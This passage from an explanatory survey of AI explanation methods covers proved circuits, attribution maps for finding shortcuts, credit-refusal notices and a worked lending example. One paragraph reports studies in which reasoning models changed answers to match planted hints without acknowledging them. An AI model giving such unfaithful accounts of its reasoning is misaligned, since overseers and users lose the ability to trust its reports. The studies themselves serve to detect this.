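with the removed components fixed at chosen values, such as 0. To prove this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and ask a verifier whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than δ. A patching-robust circuit stays within δ of the network's output at the given inputs when the removed components take any values they could have on inputs in the region. This guarantee covers a whole range of replacement values, so the result no longer depends on choosing one of them.

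The search works like the deletion algorithm for sufficient feature sets, but removes one component at a time instead of freeing one input feature. Hadad and colleagues compared it with a version that uses sampled inputs. They tested networks for handwritten digits, small colour photographs, traffic signs and the position of a taxiing aircraft, and found 100 circuits with each method for each network. The components were single neurons for digits and convolutional filters for the other tasks. The table shows the results for input robustness.

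| Images | Components, sampled | Robust, sampled | Components, proved | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Colour photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Taxiing aircraft | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The proved circuits are all robust by construction, yet they are only slightly larger than the standard ones. Between 33.3% and 63.3% of the standard circuits passed the test for patching robustness, depending on the images and on whether the search replaced removed components with 0 or with their average values. The proved circuits were again similar in size, and smaller for digits. Standard searches took less than a second on average, while finding a proved circuit took up to 90 minutes.

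A standard circuit fails if there is a single exception anywhere in the region, as in the strict test of Anchors. Hadad and colleagues write that "infinitesimal" changes break the sampled circuits, but the table shows only that many fail somewhere in a region of fixed size.

The proofs also don't guarantee that the circuit is unique, as one of the paper's examples shows. Six components compute x2, x1, x1, x1 ⊕ x2, x1 ⊕ x2 and 0, where a ⊕ b is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕, and everything cancels except x2, so the first component alone reproduces the network exactly. The second and fourth together also reproduce it, since x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2. These two circuits share no components, and neither has a component it could do without.

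The same example shows that removing one component at a time can leave unnecessary components in the circuit. The first three components together compute x2 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x1 = x2. Removing any one of them gives the wrong output, although removing the second and third together would work. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the search requires both guarantees, the patching region includes the input region, and a technical condition on the hidden values holds. Adding components to a valid circuit then never breaks it, so a single pass leaves a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed.

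Each proof covers only the region around the inputs supplied. For colour photographs, the proved circuits averaged 19 components with a standard deviation of 10, so different images clearly led to different circuits. Proving every circuit therefore doesn't remove the variation between inputs that Méloux and colleagues found. The tested networks are also tiny compared with language models, which current verifiers can't handle at full size.

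### Explanations that language models write

Language models can also explain their answers in words, which takes far less work than finding a circuit. Researchers test these explanations by adding a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)", and checking whether a model that changes its answer to match also mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found that 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of such cases, while an earlier study had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All of them followed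 some wrong hints, and the GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often but rarely mentioned it. For the newest closed models, the test could use only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full text mentions. Results also vary with the classifier used to judge the text. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports a gap of 12.9 percentage points between classifiers, partly because some count any mention of the hint and others require that the answer depend on it. Explanations still help somewhat in predicting what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other language models predicted a model's answers to altered versions of a question, and for the best-performing models, reading the explanation corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

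## When is an approximation good enough, and when is an exact method needed?

How accurate an explanation needs to be depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do and who could catch it. An engineer who suspects a fault in a model can test an explanation before acting on it, so she loses an afternoon if it is wrong. A rejected loan applicant usually can't run the lender's model, and may spend a year paying off a debt that had nothing to do with the rejection.

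### Looking for faults in a model

A common fault in neural networks is relying on a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, created a shortcut by pasting every bird in their training data onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. Shown only the backgrounds, the trained network told them apart 97% of the time.

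The attribution maps from 13 of 15 methods did show the problem. They moderately resembled an ideal map with all the importance on the background, scoring 0.44 to 0.70 on an index where identical pictures score 1. The other two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, had done best under ROAR but scored below 0.08 here.

The maps were less useful to people. In the same study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both. Across the faults tested, participants relied mainly on the model's predictions.

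These maps showed a fault that the researchers already knew about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They told only some of their 200 participants that the model might rely on a spurious cue. The table gives the median willingness to recommend a faulty model, where 5 means "definitely". TCAV measures how strongly a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, affects a class, and influence functions rank the training examples by their effect on a prediction.

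| Shown with the predictions | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made unwarned participants a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. A warning without an explanation left the median at 4. Only people given both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model, and TCAV requires the user to name the suspect concept in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and proposes a way to compare all types of explainer on unknown cues.

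False alarms are also common. Adebayo and colleagues added a text tag to dog photographs and compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The gradient map scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for a sound model that ignored the tag when choosing a breed. The methods separated the two models better on X-rays of hands. For example, integrated gradients scored 0.67 for the faulty model and 0.46 for the sound one.

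In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a larger experiment. In a 2019 demonstration, a heat map had highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, which researchers took as a sign that the classifier relied on it. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a watermark. In the second, half of each had one, so it didn't help tell them apart. In the third, none of the training pictures had a watermark.

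All five attribution methods gave the watermark extra importance in all three conditions. Whether the test picture contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the watermark's importance, while the training condition explained at most 3%. An edge detector that uses no model also highlighted the watermark. The methods gave it much less importance when bright pixels were coded as small numbers instead of large ones.

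The maps may still have been faithful. A network that has never seen a watermark may react to one, and the AUC of these networks fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.85 when most of the dogs had watermarks. A map can therefore correctly show that the watermark affects the output without showing whether the network learned it as a sign of "dog". A simple accuracy test did show this. The networks trained with more watermarks on dogs had an AUC of 0.92 on similar pictures, but only 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs.

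Heat maps can also miss a shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training pictures, and often mistook sheep for cows when the patch was missing. Grad-CAM can't highlight the patch in those pictures because it isn't there. Methods with a baseline have the same difficulty. If the output is x1, which is 1 when the patch is present and 0 when it is absent, then a baseline of 0 gives x1 a score of 0 for a sheep without the patch. A baseline of 1 would give a score of −1 and reveal the problem, but choosing it requires already suspecting the patch.

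An attribution map is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about a model's faults, as long as someone tests them. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) objects that Grad-CAM offers no natural way to test them, and proposes suppressing internal features instead. For a visible cue, though, pasting the cue into other pictures is enough. Adebayo and colleagues did this to confirm which of their models were faulty. The faulty models switched to the expected class more than 85% of the time, and the sound ones less than 10%. An exact attribution would add little here, because the maps mislead for reasons other than sampling error.

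### Combining many maps

Some shortcuts aren't visible to people at all. Networks can often detect a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, for example, and may use it to predict a disease that was more common in one sex in the training data. Pasting a cue into a picture isn't possible in this case. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, a paper from December 2025, instead combines the maps of a whole test set:

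1. Train two more networks to compare with the one under audit. One does the same task but learns from data balanced by sex, and the other predicts sex.
2. Divide every heat map into regions, rank the regions by importance, and take each region's median rank over all the images.
3. Remove from the rankings of the audited network and the sex network whatever the balanced network's ranking can account for, and correlate what is left.

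A high correlation means that the audited network focuses on the same parts of the image as the sex network, beyond the overlap that the task requires. For a network that had learned hair colour from photographs in which nearly all the blond people were women, the correlation was 0.96. It fell below 0 as the training data included more exceptions. For chest X-rays, it fell from about 0.9 towards 0.

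The researchers then reduced the influence of the suspect regions on the network's predictions. In the hair-colour task, this raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 21% to 75% for one network and from 17% to 38% for another. Shuffling the regions left the first network's accuracy at about 21%, so their location mattered. The method helped less with chest X-rays, perhaps because signs of a patient's sex are spread over the whole image. One network improved from 26% to 30%, and the other got slightly worse.

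This method does not find unknown shortcuts, because it needs a label for the suspected attribute. With those labels, one can compare accuracy between groups, which revealed the bias in these experiments without heat maps. Anyone who has trained the balanced network could also use it instead of the faulty one. The maps are still useful for showing where the shortcut is, especially when balancing the data would mean discarding much of it.

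### Reasons owed to an applicant

Since the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender in the United States that refuses credit has had to send the applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender therefore cannot give a plausible reason that the model did not use. In 2025, the responsible agency withdrew guidance that had explicitly applied this requirement to complex algorithms, but the duty itself remains.

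The rules don't require a particular method. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. One official example compares her with the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for more complex models. It groups related columns into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history. It then computes each factor's Shapley value, using an approved profile as the baseline, and identifies the factors that contribute most to the difference between the applicant and that profile.

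Shanklin and colleagues asked which of these choices the notice's purpose can justify. They support using an approved profile because the notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. They would choose one close to the approval line, since she needs to know what kept her from qualifying. The procedure allows this, but Nair and colleagues' example uses a favourable profile built from the 75th percentile of every column, which shows how she differs from a very good applicant.

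They find Shapley values harder to justify when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and high credit utilisation (using most of one's available credit) together raise the model's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally between credit history and utilisation, so a notice listing the top two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting the utilisation alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the utilisation figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

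Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the same fault as occlusion does for g. If two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, and more computation can't answer it because every number in the example is already exact.

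### When the lender has an interest in the answer

Someone looking for faults in a model wants explanations that reveal them, but a lender may prefer reasons that are hard to challenge. Bordt and colleagues (2022), cited by Shanklin and colleagues, argued that post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose when the parties' interests conflict. Because many methods and baselines are defensible, the lender can choose one that gives a convenient result. With enough effort, developers can make a biased model's explanations look harmless.

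Exact methods only partly protect against this. If a regulator knows the method, the baseline and the grouping of factors, it can recompute an exact score and catch a false one. But a lender that can choose those settings can publish exact scores that suit it, and for g it can choose between two sets that are both proved sufficient. It would help to require lenders to fix the settings before they see individual cases and to let an auditor run the model.

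Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act lets people affected by certain decisions ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers some systems the Act classes as high-risk, including credit scoring, and does not prescribe an explanation method. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the Omnibus moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Credit scoring falls under the earlier date, so the right will probably have little practical effect on lenders before then.

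### Should the model be its own explanation?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. According to *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026), she objects that post-hoc explanations are unstable and often unfaithful, and that they offer no formal guarantee of accountability. Rudin also points out that an explanation that agreed with the model everywhere could replace it, and any other explanation must be wrong somewhere.

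This last argument applies to explanations that imitate the whole model, but not to narrower ones, such as a proof that x1 alone is sufficient for g's output.

*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) notes that interpretable models may predict less well than neural networks. Rudin disputes that this is generally true for tables with meaningful columns. A lender can find out by training both kinds of model on its own data. If an additive model is about as accurate as the network, it is hard to justify using the network to assess applicants.

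Images are harder because readers can't interpret a rule about individual pixels. One solution is a concept bottleneck, a model that first scores named concepts and then classifies the image from those scores. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) reports that such a model can use very few concepts per decision with a small loss of accuracy. The final step is readable, but an ordinary network still computes the concept scores. *Attri-Net* (2024) presents a chest X-ray model that displays what it has learned about each disease as a picture. After the researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to some training images, it was clearly visible in the picture for an enlarged heart.

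A model built to explain itself can also be unfaithful. Seth and Sankarapu give the example of attention weights, which some researchers treated as a built-in explanation until tests cast doubt on them. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) studies text models in which one part selects some words and another classifies the text from those words alone. Such a model can introduce a false correlation even if the data contain none. For example, if the selector picks a comma from positive reviews and a full stop from negative ones, the classifier can learn to classify reviews by their punctuation. The selected text then determines the decision but doesn't show what in the review led to it.

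Leonelli argues that Rudin's choice is no longer available for language models, because nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. He would restrict the language model to turning documents into values for a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and their probabilities that experts specify in advance, and use that network for the reasoning. People could then challenge a particular link in the diagram. Leonelli concedes that translating text into variables is unsolved. The Bayesian network can flag inconsistent values, but if the language model misreads an income of 52,000 as 25,000 and the other values fit, the result will be wrong even though the reasoning is transparent.

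### Matching the method to the claim

An estimate is good enough if its error is small compared with the difference that decides the answer, or if someone will test the claim before relying on it. A proof is necessary when the claim allows no exceptions. The table applies these criteria to five uses.

| Use | Claim needed | Adequate method | Present size limit | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
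| Finding a fault | The model may rely on this cue | Attribution, then a test on edited inputs | None in practice for gradients | How often adding or removing the cue changes the decision |
| Main reasons for a refusal | These factors account for most of the gap to approval | Shapley values against a stated profile | Exact for about 20 to 25 factors in small networks | The profile, the grouping, and the gap between the last reason named and the next |
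| Advice to an applicant | This change would reverse the decision | Running the model on the changed application | None | The change tested and the model version |
| Showing that certain facts were enough | The decision holds whatever the other features are | Proved sufficient set | Small networks, seconds to hours per decision | The permitted range and other minimal sets |
| Describing a lender's system in general | Models trained this way usually rely most on this factor | Average over retrained models | The cost of training them | How many of the models agree |

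### One refusal from start to finish

The applicant with four adverse factors shows how these methods fit together. Let H, U, D and Q stand for short history, high utilisation, delinquency and inquiries, each 1 if it counts against her and 0 if not. A network with a single ReLU computes her risk score:

4 × ReLU(H + U − 1) + 3D + 2.5Q

The lender refuses anyone with a score above 6. Hers is 9.5.

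Suppose the lender estimates the Shapley values by averaging over random orders, using a profile with no adverse factors as the baseline. In every order, the delinquency gets 3 points and the inquiries get 2.5, but the shared 4 points go entirely to whichever of history and utilisation is added second. With ten orders, one of those two ranks above the inquiries in 34% of runs, which changes the notice. With 100 orders, this happens in about 1% of runs. But four factors have only 16 combinations, so the lender can quickly compute the exact values, which are the same in every run.

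The exact notice names the delinquency and the inquiries. The table shows what happens if she corrects one factor.

| Factor corrected | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| History | 5.5 | Approved |
| Utilisation | 5.5 | Approved |
| Delinquency | 6.5 | Refused |
| Inquiries | 7 | Refused |

Changing either of the factors missing from the notice would be enough to get her approved, but changing either of the named ones would not. Shanklin and colleagues recommend a baseline near the approval line, which corrects this. The approved profiles closest to the line score 5.5, and all include a delinquency and inquiries. Compared with any of them, the delinquency and inquiries get 0, and the 4 points go to history, to utilisation, or equally to both. This works here but doesn't settle how to treat interactions in general.

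Suppose the lender retrains the model, and that short history and high utilisation always occurred together in its data. Networks that compute 4H + 3D + 2.5Q or 4U + 3D + 2.5Q would have made the same predictions on that data as the original. With the original baseline, the main reasons would be history and delinquency for the first network, and utilisation and delinquency for the second. Reducing her utilisation would help her under the second but not the first, so the notice has to describe the model that refused her, and any advice should say that it applies to that version. As with the two income columns, treating history and utilisation as a single factor would keep the notice the same, because the pair scores 4 in all three models.

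None of this proves that the refusal would have stood if other facts had been different. If history, utilisation and delinquency keep their values, the score is at least 4 + 3 = 7 for any Q between 0 and 1, so these three factors are sufficient for the refusal. The set is minimal because letting any one of them vary can lower the score to 4 or less. The only other minimal set is history, utilisation and inquiries, which keeps the score at 6.5 or above. History and utilisation appear in both sets, although the first notice mentioned neither.

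Such a proof is most valuable if the model also reads something it arguably shouldn't, such as the applicant's postcode. If a verifier shows that her financial record was enough to produce the same decision with any permitted postcode, her own postcode can't have been decisive. Testing a thousand sampled postcodes and finding no change in the decision would make this likely but could miss an exception. The proof covers only this applicant and this version of the model, so the lender would need a new one for the next applicant, who might have been approved at a different address.
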